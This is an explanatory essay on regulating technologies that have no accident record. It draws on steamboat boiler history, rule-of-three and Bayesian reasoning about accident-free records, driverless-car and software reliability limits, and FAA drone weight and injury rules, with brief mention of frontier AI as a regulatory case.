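# Setting safety rules for technologies that have no accident record yet

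## Why safety rules usually follow accidents, and what is missing without them

Governments and standards bodies set safety rules for the makers and users of a technology to keep it from killing or injuring people. The rules cover matters like the thickness of a boiler plate, the training of a pilot and the testing of a train's brakes. Most were written after a run of accidents. Engineers study the wreckage, officials count the dead, and regulators then forbid whatever went wrong.

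Regulators sometimes have to set rules for a technology before it has an accident record, which is the number of harmful events relative to the amount of use in which they happened. They have done this for rockets, drones and other new technologies, and have had to find substitutes for the record. An old case in which the record did exist shows most clearly what those substitutes must supply.

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as the hot water and steam under pressure in a steam boiler. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same boiler poses a larger risk on a crowded boat than in an empty field. Exposure is the amount of use over which harm could have occurred, such as flight hours, launches or, for steamboats, the total miles travelled by everyone on board.

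### Steam boilers

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful American steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion came in 1816, near Marietta, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A year later the city council of Philadelphia appointed a panel to look into the danger. The panel could not say why boilers exploded, but it recommended that every boiler carry two safety valves, one of them locked against tampering, and undergo tests much like those for gun barrels. The state legislature ignored the panel. The panel had reasoned from an analog hazard, a better-understood danger whose data stand in for the data a new technology lacks.

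In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed perhaps sixty people at Memphis, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out what was happening inside boilers. Its experimenters built test boilers and blew some of them up in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded, and they showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler just as a sudden one could. They also found that a safety device French law required on steamboats was unreliable. The device was an alloy that was supposed to melt when the boiler overheated, but steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the alloy and make it less effective.

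Congress still did not act until the Moselle blew up at Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people. The Act that followed required inspections but set no criteria for them, and the inspectors' only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat. A second Act, in 1852, was far more specific. It required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times the boiler's working pressure, and it required one safety valve to be kept in a locked case. The Philadelphia proposals had included both ideas thirty-five years earlier.

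Factories later went through the same sequence of accidents followed by rules. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the society's first decade. In March 1905, a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts then adopted boiler rules, and ASME published its first national code, a 114-page book, in 1915.

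### What a rule-writer gets from accidents

The most obvious thing missing without an accident record is a list of the ways the technology fails. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that steamboat boilers exploded overwhelmingly at or near docks. The pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so when the boat stopped, the pumps stopped too, while the fires kept burning. The water level fell, and bare metal overheated and weakened. Boatmen knew that low water and explosions went together long before they knew why, and that was enough to suggest a pump that kept working at the dock. If a boiler ran low and an engineer refilled it in time, that would count as a precursor, an event that did no serious harm but completed part of a path to an accident.

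Accident data can also be used to work out how often accidents happen, but only if the exposure is known. A contributor to Scientific American recalled that before the 1852 law "disasters were constantly on the increase". There was some truth to this in raw numbers. The table below multiplies Langlois and colleagues' rates for the western rivers by their estimates of the person-miles travelled by passengers and crew.

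| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 4 | 30 | 0.080 | 0.60 |
| 1838 | 594 | 14 | 282 | 0.024 | 0.47 |
| 1851 | 1,792 | 10 | 150 | 0.0056 | 0.084 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 5 | 10 | 0.0022 | 0.0044 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 6 | 111 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |

Between 1825 and 1851, yearly deaths rose fivefold, but travel on the rivers grew about 36-fold, so the death rate fell to about a seventh of its earlier level. Someone who knew only the number of deaths would have concluded that boilers were getting worse, when they were getting much safer for any given journey. Most of that improvement came before any effective federal rule.

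The severity of explosions varied more than their frequency. The Moselle explosion alone caused over half of the deaths in 1838. Explosions were about as rare in 1860 as in 1853, but eleven times as many people died in them. In 1865, thirteen years after the stricter law, boilers on the Sultana exploded near Memphis and more than 1,500 people died, the worst maritime disaster in American history.

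Finally, accidents provide evidence of whether a precaution works, which is the hardest thing to get without them. Langlois and colleagues tested both Acts by checking whether explosion rates fell by more than the existing downward trend predicted. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. In 1853, the first full year under the second Act, there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with the 0.0095 implied by the earlier trend. The effect disappeared when the economists reran the test as if the law had arrived in 1848 or 1850, which suggests that the break belongs to 1852. Other changes may still explain some of the drop, because better pumps, better gauges and a widely circulated government report on the causes of explosions all arrived within a few years of the Act. Langlois and colleagues suspect that federal research may have saved more lives than federal inspection did.

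Rule-writers who lack all this can still get things right, as the Philadelphia panel did. They can also aim at the wrong target. In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour, the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines. Langlois and colleagues doubt that high-pressure boilers were the more dangerous kind, and note that in the early years low-pressure boilers injured more people. (That is a count and not a rate, so it does not settle the question either.)

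### Three kinds of empty record

Some technologies, such as gene drives, have no accident record because nobody has used them. A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half of an animal's offspring inherit, so it can spread through a wild population. Several research teams hope to use one against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. No one has released such mosquitoes in the wild, according to *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026) by Target Malaria, a research consortium that hopes to begin field trials by 2030. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads Africa Needs Data on Gene Edited Mosquitos* reports that even modest releases have made mosquito populations collapse in cages and large indoor enclosures. These results are good evidence that the drive spreads, but not of how a release would affect other species or neighboring countries.

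A technology may also have no accident record because people have used it too little for its failures to turn up. American steamboats ran for nine years, from 1807 to 1816, without a deadly boiler explosion. Even in 1825, when the rate was high, the western rivers had only one explosion for every 12.6 million person-miles, so a handful of early boats could easily have run for years without one, whatever the condition of their boilers. Statistics can show how much use it takes before a clean record is good evidence of safety, and it is usually more than people expect.

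The remaining possibility is that failures happen and nobody reports them. Steamboat explosions were too public to hide, but owners could withhold the details. When the Treasury sent two investigators to the Atlantic coast and the Mississippi valley in 1830, steamboat owners and officers refused to help, saying the matter was none of the government's business. If they knew of cracked plates or boilers that had nearly run dry, they did not tell officials. This kind of silence is the most dangerous for a regulator, because unreported failures look like safety from outside. AI has a milder version of this problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

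The remedy depends on why the accident record is lacking. If the technology has had little use, more use will build the record, at some risk to people nearby. If operators have kept their records to themselves, a duty to report will fill the gap. If nobody has used the technology at all, the regulator has to rely on experiments and models, which may not be enough. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, points out that scientists have published on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth since the 1960s and still cannot say whether the world could ever do it responsibly. In the plan Gruener introduces, the *SAI Research Roadmap*, Reflective allows four to eight years and $70 million to $150 million for a phase of small outdoor experiments. It expects that phase to remove about a quarter of the uncertainty over how well the particles cool. The check for unexpected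 effects of the cooling comes in the final phase, after the cooling has begun.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge gave this problem its standard form. A new technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, other things have come to depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 a government could have altered its design or use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. By the time everybody could see the pollution, the car was very hard to change.

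Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not help, and advised choosing options that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and cost little to undo. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that ease of correction costs money and that the advice does not say how much to spend on it. An official who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy seems right about the cost, but people can often tell from how a technology works whether a failure could be undone, even before the technology has any record. A gene drive, unlike a drone, spreads by itself, so its release may be hard to undo.

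A more basic objection is that a new technology need not do harm in new ways. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that most of the successes of environmental and safety regulation since the 1970s involved familiar flows of energy and materials, even where the machines were novel. Regulation had more trouble when the way of doing harm was itself newly discovered, as when chemists found that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. It also had trouble with technologies that are hard to define or bound, among which the article lists AI and climate engineering. Even in the easy cases, rules lagged behind the harm before catching up, and the article counts this as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay. Steamboat boilers fit this pattern, with thirty-six years passing between the first deadly explosion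 and a law that worked. The country could bear the delay, despite the terrible loss of life, because each explosion destroyed one boat and the operators of the others could learn from it.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI. It adds to Collingridge's version the risk that a premature rule will itself become entrenched and stay in force without doing anything useful. The steamboat laws are an example, since the feeble inspection system of 1838 still applied to boats that carried no passengers many years after 1852.

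### Four technologies and frontier AI

How much a regulator can afford to learn from accidents therefore depends on whether a failure can be reversed and on who suffers it.

A failed space launch is over within minutes, and the operator can ground the rocket until engineers find the fault. The people at risk include those under the flight path, most of whom had no say in the launch.

Commercial drones fail on a smaller scale, by falling on someone or striking an aircraft. An injury may be permanent, but the regulator can stop further flights at once, and a crash threatens at most a few people unless it brings down an airliner.

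A gene drive may be impossible to recall once it has spread through a wild insect population. It would affect, for better or worse, everyone who lives where the insects do, including people in countries that never approved the release.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, mainly by using aircraft to put particles in the stratosphere. The particles would fall out within a year or two if the flights stopped, but the warming they had masked would then return quickly, affecting the whole world.

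Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company can withdraw one that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that others have downloaded or undo what someone has already done with a model. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) notes that society, not the developer, bears the harm from some of the worst outcomes, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help.

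A regulator who has to write rules for any of these before the accidents arrive faces roughly the following tasks, in this order.

1. Find out why the record is empty, and how much exposure lies behind it.
2. Look for analog hazards whose data can stand in for the missing ones, and check how far the likeness goes.
3. Where no analog is close enough, calculate the risk from its parts: how often each component might fail, where the harm would go, and how many people would be there.
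4. Set an acceptable risk level, the highest calculated risk at which the activity may go ahead.
5. Require operators to report precursors, and do it before use begins. The steamboat owners of 1830 are a fair guide to what happens when reporting is voluntary.
6. Choose between open use, staged licensing (permission in steps, each depending on evidence from the one before) and a moratorium, a temporary stop that ends on a date or a condition. Arguments over the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators need not wait for proof of harm before they act, mostly concern this choice.
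7. Revise the rules as exposure accumulates, having decided beforehand what evidence would loosen or tighten them.

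## What a record with no accidents proves

The steamboats' nine years without an accident proved very little about their safety, and the same is true for any new rocket or drone that has not yet hurt anyone. Regulators need to know how high the true accident rate could still be, and they can find this with a short calculation if every flight carries the same risk.

### The rule of three

Suppose an operator makes n launches, each with the same unknown probability p of an accident, and no launch affects any other. The chance of getting through one launch safely is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The next step is to find the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

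(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a rocket has flown n times without an accident, the 95% upper bound on its accident rate is about 3/n per flight. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A rocket with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of flying n times without an accident.

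After 100 launches without an accident, the bound is about 3%, or one launch in 34 if one solves the equation exactly. The regulator can more or less rule out a rocket that fails one time in ten. A rocket that fails one time in fifty is still quite possible, since it would get through 100 launches cleanly about 13% of the time. (Most new rockets have flown far less than this, so regulators have to assign them a failure probability by other means.)

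Stricter safety targets require proportionally more accident-free operation. To show that a drone has at most one accident per million flight hours, its operator needs three million hours without an accident. A single drone flying nonstop would take 342 years, and a fleet of 1,000 flying eight hours a day would take about a year.

The 95% measures how rarely a bad rocket would pass the test. It is not the probability that this rocket is good, which also depends on how likely a bad rocket was before the test.

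### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research institute RAND, applies this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a single death to show that they were no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

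That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. Once deaths occur, the tester has to measure the death rate, which requires much longer distances.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles, 2013 | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no worse than this, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure a rate at this level to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
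| Miles to show a rate 20% better than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, so 173 million miles without a death would have been enough to show that self-driving cars were as safe as that year's drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

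Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. The company puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about 3 for its cars and 58 for human drivers. Chance does not plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. An independent study covering roughly 50 million miles found a smaller gap on a different measure, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

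It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Their total is close to 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a record without a death, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a significant result. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected over this distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths about 5% of the time and at most one about 21% of the time, so a single death, even one that another driver caused, would leave the question unsettled. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways, which Waymo's published comparison excludes.

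Kalra and Paddock were right that deployment would come before the evidence of safety. Waymo built this record by running a taxi service on public roads, so other road users bore part of the risk while it collected the evidence.

### Starting from a prior belief

Officials usually want to know how likely a technology is to be safe, given its record. They can calculate this with Bayesian statistics, but they need a prior, which is an estimate of how likely the technology is to be safe without considering the record.

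*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works through an example with RAND's numbers. A developer aims to build a car 100 times safer than a human driver. Before any road testing, an assessor is 90% sure that the developer has succeeded. To be cautious, the assessor assumes that if the developer has failed, the car is only just worse than a human driver, since that is the hardest kind of bad car to rule out with a clean record.

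The car then drives 69 million miles without killing anyone. A car that met the goal would do this 99% of the time, compared with 47% for a car just worse than a human driver. A clean record is therefore about 2.1 times as likely if the car meets the goal, and the assessor multiplies the prior odds by that factor. Odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets the goal become 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

An assessor who started out doubtful would need much more driving. The first and last rows below are results from Zhao and colleagues, and the middle row applies the same formula.

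| Prior belief that the car met its goal | Miles without a death to be 95% sure it is at least as safe as a human driver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

After 69 million miles without a death, the confident assessor reaches 95% and the doubtful one only 19%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they started very far apart, and a record of that length with no deaths only roughly doubles anyone's odds. If the fleet had driven long enough to have hundreds of deaths, both could estimate the rate closely and their starting points would hardly matter.

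Choosing a neutral-looking prior does not solve this. Zhao and colleagues point out that people often pick a prior because it is mathematically convenient, and that with few or no failures the conclusion may then rest on assumptions nobody meant to make. In their method, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the analysis then uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

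### Software that almost never fails

If a safety target is strict enough, showing that a technology meets it would take an impractical amount of operation without accidents. Regulators of civil aircraft have long asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that at this rate a given system, one of many on an aircraft, would still have about a one in ten chance of causing such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

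By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a technology has fewer than one accident per billion hours of use would take three billion hours without an accident. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), made a similar calculation at NASA for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

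Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts from complete ignorance and watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours without failing, this observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours. Anyone who is that confident after a short test must have more or less believed it beforehand.

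Engineers have tried to shorten the testing by fixing each bug as it appears and projecting the falling failure rate into the future. Butler and Finelli did this with experimental data on six programs. For one program, they calculated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the software was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The search takes so long because testing finds the bugs that cause frequent errors first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

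Another hope was redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all three versions, and the majority answer wins. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the combined system fails only about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli show that testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see this happen. They would then think the system was about 300 times safer than it was. In a well-known experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so different teams make mistakes in the same places.

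The limit is less strict for software that seldom has to act. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run ten inputs a second, they can run the necessary cases in 16 days, though Butler and Finelli think that slow systems usually take longer to test. Later writers treated the 1993 results as a fixed ceiling on what anyone can prove about software, often a failure probability of one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected that reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. How much one can prove depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

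### Where the assumptions fail

All of these calculations treat every mile or hour as equivalent, which is rarely true. Flight-control software is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a thousand hours of long flights is weaker evidence than a thousand hours of short ones, and counting flights may be better than counting hours. Crash rates also vary by city. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but it cannot adjust for the time of day because nobody publishes suitable data on human driving. None of its cities gets much snow, so its record can't be used to judge how safely its cars drive in snow.

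Trials may also fail to be independent. Suppose the 100 clean launches came in ten batches, and the rockets in each batch shared parts and a ground crew, so that they would all have succeeded or failed together. The operator then has ten trials, and the upper bound rises from 3% to 26%. It is hard to tell from a clean record alone whether the launches were linked in this way. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, in its models, isolated failures can allow confidence in a system to keep growing towards certainty, while failures in a row mean that much more testing is necessary. A plausible reason is that an isolated failure is evidence that the tests are not all repeating one another.

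A design change can greatly reduce what a clean record proves. Suppose that version A of a car has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for the confident assessor above, and the developer then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, the earlier miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, Zhao and colleagues find that B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. At 80%, B needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed. A's miles cannot remove the doubt about whether B is as good as A, and they can even increase it, because the better A turns out to be, the harder it is to believe that B is at least as good.

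Developers change software constantly, and a fatal accident almost forces them to change it. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the redesign after a death can make the data on deaths obsolete. The fix may also introduce a new fault, with no limit in principle to how bad it could be. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that dividing them up would leave too few for statistics. Pooling is reasonable for judging the fleet's record so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

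The same loss occurs when an unchanged design moves to a new setting. Waymo's published comparison covers city streets because the company had driven too little on freeways to compare. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California called the cars an "imminent hazard" and pulled them off freeways. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The city record was correct, but it did not cover the conditions in which these incidents occurred.

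How much a record with no accidents proves also depends on how many accidents get reported. If operators report only half of them, the upper bound on the accident rate is 6/n instead of 3/n, and if they report none, there is no bound. American road-safety officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers never reach the police, and Waymo raises its human benchmark for injuries to allow for this. Waymo's own record is probably more complete, because federal rules require it to report even minor contact. Few new technologies have such a requirement from the start. Where one exists, it can also cover near misses, which are more common than accidents.

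### What engineering evidence can add

Engineers know a good deal about a machine before it is first used, and regulators should count that knowledge. It saved the confident assessor 200 million miles, but the 90% is difficult to justify.

Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from a separate safety system that monitors the main one and stops the car if something goes wrong. This monitor can be simple enough for engineers to check by conventional methods, even if the driving software is not. The checks would then have to show that the car and monitor together probably meet a much stricter target than the regulator's. Confidence in the checks should be based on the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and then proved safe over long use.

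A development method's track record is usually short. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten products and all ten turned out to be extremely reliable. According to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini give, someone who began with no opinion of the method should give the eleventh product an 11/12 chance of succeeding. The remaining one-in-twelve chance of failure is far higher than one in a billion. Mathematical proofs that a program matches its specification help, but the specification may describe the world wrongly. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

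Simulation has a similar weakness. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars avoid the mistakes that lead human drivers into fatal crashes. The simulation cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, because the sample contains none.

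A strong prior also helps only while the record stays clean. If one person dies, the confident assessor in Zhao and colleagues' paper needs 3.9 billion miles to conclude that the death rate is below 0.41 per 100 million miles, while someone who began with a flat prior needs 1.15 billion. The strong prior had reduced the miles needed by giving weight to the possibility that the car was almost perfect, and a death makes that possibility less likely.

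Regulators can instead avoid needing any single piece of software to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to show that level, and testers can run that many. This practice was not followed everywhere. According to Littlewood and Strigini, by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than the one for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion trials without a failure.

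## Borrowing estimates from hazards already understood

When a new technology has not been used enough to show how dangerous it is, a regulator can borrow figures from a hazard that people have already measured. The Philadelphia panel of 1817 did this when it based its boiler tests on those for gun barrels, since both are metal vessels that can burst from internal pressure.

1. Name the way harm occurs, as narrowly as possible. "Drones injure people" is too broad to look up, but "a falling drone hits someone on the head" is narrow enough.
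2. Find a known hazard that does harm in the same way.
3. Transfer the measured relation, such as the chance of a fractured skull at each level of impact energy. The old hazard's overall accident rate is less useful, because it also depends on where and how much people use the older technology.
4. List the differences between the two hazards, and work out whether each one makes the new technology look safer or more dangerous than it is.

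In the boiler case, the fourth step would have shown that a gun barrel is under pressure for an instant, while a boiler is under pressure for hours at a time as its plates heat up and corrode. A boiler could therefore pass the borrowed gunmaker's test and burst a few months later. Testing it only once would be too lenient, and the 1852 Act required the test every year.

### The 250-gram drone

Drones are a good case for studying this method, because American regulators published the figures they borrowed and researchers later checked some of them in crash tests. In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, decided that hobbyists would have to register their drones. It asked a task force of drone makers, retailers, pilots' associations and others which drones were harmless enough to leave out. After three days of meetings, the FAA UAS Registration Task Force's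 *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015) recommended exempting drones that weigh 250 grams or less. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system.)

The task force considered one way a drone could do harm, by failing in flight and falling on someone's head. It left out collisions with aircraft because it had no data on them. Its key figure was a 30% chance that an object carrying 80 joules of energy would kill a person it hit on the head. It borrowed this figure from a report by the research organization MITRE, which drew on a British defence ministry study.

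The next step was to find the weight at which a falling drone carries 80 joules. A falling object stops speeding up when air resistance equals its weight:

mg = ½ρSCV²

Here m is the drone's mass, g is gravity, ρ is air density (1.225 kilograms per cubic metre), S is the area facing the airflow, C is the drag coefficient and V is the speed. The task force assumed an area of 0.02 square metres and a drag coefficient of 0.3. With those values, a drone carries 80 joules if it weighs about 250 grams and falls at about 25 metres per second.

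The task force then calculated how often such a drone would kill someone. It assumed one failure every 100 flight hours, over a dense city with 10,000 people per square mile (0.0039 per square metre), a fifth of them outdoors and unprotected:

(0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3) / 100 ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

That is 4.7 deaths per 100 million flight hours. The task force compared this with an acceptable risk of about one in a billion for commercial air transport and an actual risk of about 5 in 100,000 for general aviation, which is mostly private flying. It judged the result reasonably acceptable.

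The table below changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which puts the drone above a crowd for the whole flight.

| Input | Task force's value | Alternative | Deaths per 100 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures | 100 | 1,000 | 0.47 |
| People per square mile | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.47 |
| Area struck | 0.02 m² | 0.09 m² | 21 |
| Share of people unsheltered | 20% | 100% | 23 |
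| Chance of death if struck | 30% | 100% | 16 |
| Density and shelter together | City, 20% unsheltered | One person per m², all unsheltered | 6,000 |

The failure rate was a guess, but it is the easiest input to replace with a measurement. By the rule of three, 3,000 flight hours without a failure would show that a drone fails less than once in 1,000 hours.

The area is probably too small, because the formula counts only the drone's outline, 10 by 20 centimetres, and treats the people below as points. A standing adult seen from above covers about 0.09 square metres, according to body measurements used in *FAA UAS Center of Excellence Task A4* (Arterburn, Ewing and colleagues, 2017), a study for the FAA of how badly falling drones injure people. Using that area raises the result more than fourfold but overcounts deaths, because many of the extra strikes would miss the head.

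The drag coefficient is wrong in the other direction. Arterburn and colleagues estimated 0.96 from simulated airflow around a common quadcopter. With that value and the same area, a 250-gram drone would land with only about 26 joules, and a drone would have to weigh about 440 grams to reach 80 joules.

A bigger problem is that the risk calculation hardly depends on the drone's weight. Suppose a much heavier drone had five times the area and killed everyone it hit. The result would be 78 deaths per 100 million flight hours, still about a sixty-fourth of the figure for general aviation. By that standard the task force could have defended a far higher limit. (It is a generous standard, because most people who die in private aircraft chose to board them.)

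Some members of the task force thought the limit would force people to register toys, while others wanted no exemption at all. They agreed that the FAA should not reuse the 250-gram limit for operating rules unless safety concerns required it. But in 2021 the FAA allowed drones up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) to fly over people without an injury test. When the drone maker DJI and others objected, the FAA replied that it had not relied only on the task force, and cited its own analysis and the advice of a later committee. That committee had given the task force's choice of 0.55 pounds as one reason for its advice.

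### Injury limits from rocket debris

For heavier drones, the FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) limits how severely a drone could injure someone. A Category 2 drone must not be able to cause a worse injury than a rigid object would by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, which is like being hit by a one-pound steel weight dropped from 11 feet. The limit rises to 25 foot-pounds in Category 3, but those drones may not fly over open-air gatherings. They may only pass briefly over other people, or fly over a closed site where everyone has had notice. Drones in both categories must have no exposed blades that would cut skin.

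Both numbers come from rocketry. In proposing the rule, FAA (2019) explained that its space-launch regulations treat 11 foot-pounds as the energy at which falling debris could cause a casualty. A casualty here means an injury of at least level 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). Being unconscious for one to six hours can count as level 3. The Range Commanders Council, which sets safety standards for American test ranges, associates 11 foot-pounds with a low probability of serious injury and 25 with a low probability of death.

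The injury data are older and come from quite different events. Arterburn and colleagues traced the Council's curves to work by Feinstein, who drew on military experiments that used live animals, carcasses and human cadavers to learn what fragments from an explosion do to a body. The results are valid only for objects of up to two pounds. The Council also averaged the risk over people standing, sitting and lying flat, and soldiers lie flat more often than people in a city do.

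A comparison with baseball also raises doubts about using these figures for other objects. The Council's curve for the head gives a 90 percent chance of death from a blow of 79 foot-pounds. A baseball pitched at 90 miles per hour carries about 86 foot-pounds. Batters wear helmets, but it is still hard to believe that nearly every such pitch to an unprotected head would be fatal.

The FAA set its limits by assuming that a drone has already failed and hit someone, so they restrict only the injury that follows. The agency did not use the debris data to estimate how many people drones would hurt, so it did not need a failure rate, which it admitted it was uncertain about. Because the limits are no looser for a drone that rarely fails, the FAA added a separate category for drones that have passed its airworthiness certification.

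### Crash tests against steel, wood and cadavers

The FAA paid a group of universities called ASSURE to find out whether drones injure people in the same way as debris. In the first study, by Arterburn and colleagues, engineers ran 24 tests in which they hit a crash-test dummy on the head with a Phantom 3, a DJI quadcopter weighing about 2.7 pounds, from above, at an angle and from the front. They then dropped a steel plate and a wooden block of the same weight onto the dummy at similar speeds.

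| | Phantom 3 | Wood | Steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of a moderate or worse head injury | under 0.1% | 99% | 99% |
| Average chance of a serious or worse neck injury | under 12.5% | 66% | 67% |
| Estimated energy at which skull fractures begin (foot-pounds) | 128 to 181 | about 23 | about 23 |

The experiment is convincing because the engineers also tested steel and wood. If they had tested only the drone, a critic could have said that a dummy built for car crashes was not sensitive enough to register smaller blows. But the dummy registered severe injuries from the steel and wood, roughly as the Council's data predicted. The data were sound for rigid objects but badly wrong for a plastic drone, which bends on impact and often rolls off the head.

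The figures of 128 and 181 foot-pounds are less certain, because the researchers got them by extending a trend line. Small differences in aim also greatly affect the force. Three frontal impacts at the same speed produced peak forces of 25, 43 and 61 times the weight of the dummy's head.

A later, larger study, *Task A14* (Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues, 2021), tested 16 drones and other objects weighing between 0.75 and 13.2 pounds, and included 41 impacts on cadavers. Only one of the 33 high-speed drone impacts on cadavers caused a visible skeletal injury, and none caused a serious one. In matched tests, the peak acceleration of the dummy's head was on average 40% lower than that of the cadavers' heads, so dummy tests may understate how hard drones hit. Cadaver tests can reveal broken bones but not concussions, which an autopsy can't detect. The researchers suspected that concussion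 might be common in harder collisions, and warned that nobody had validated a way to predict it for drones.

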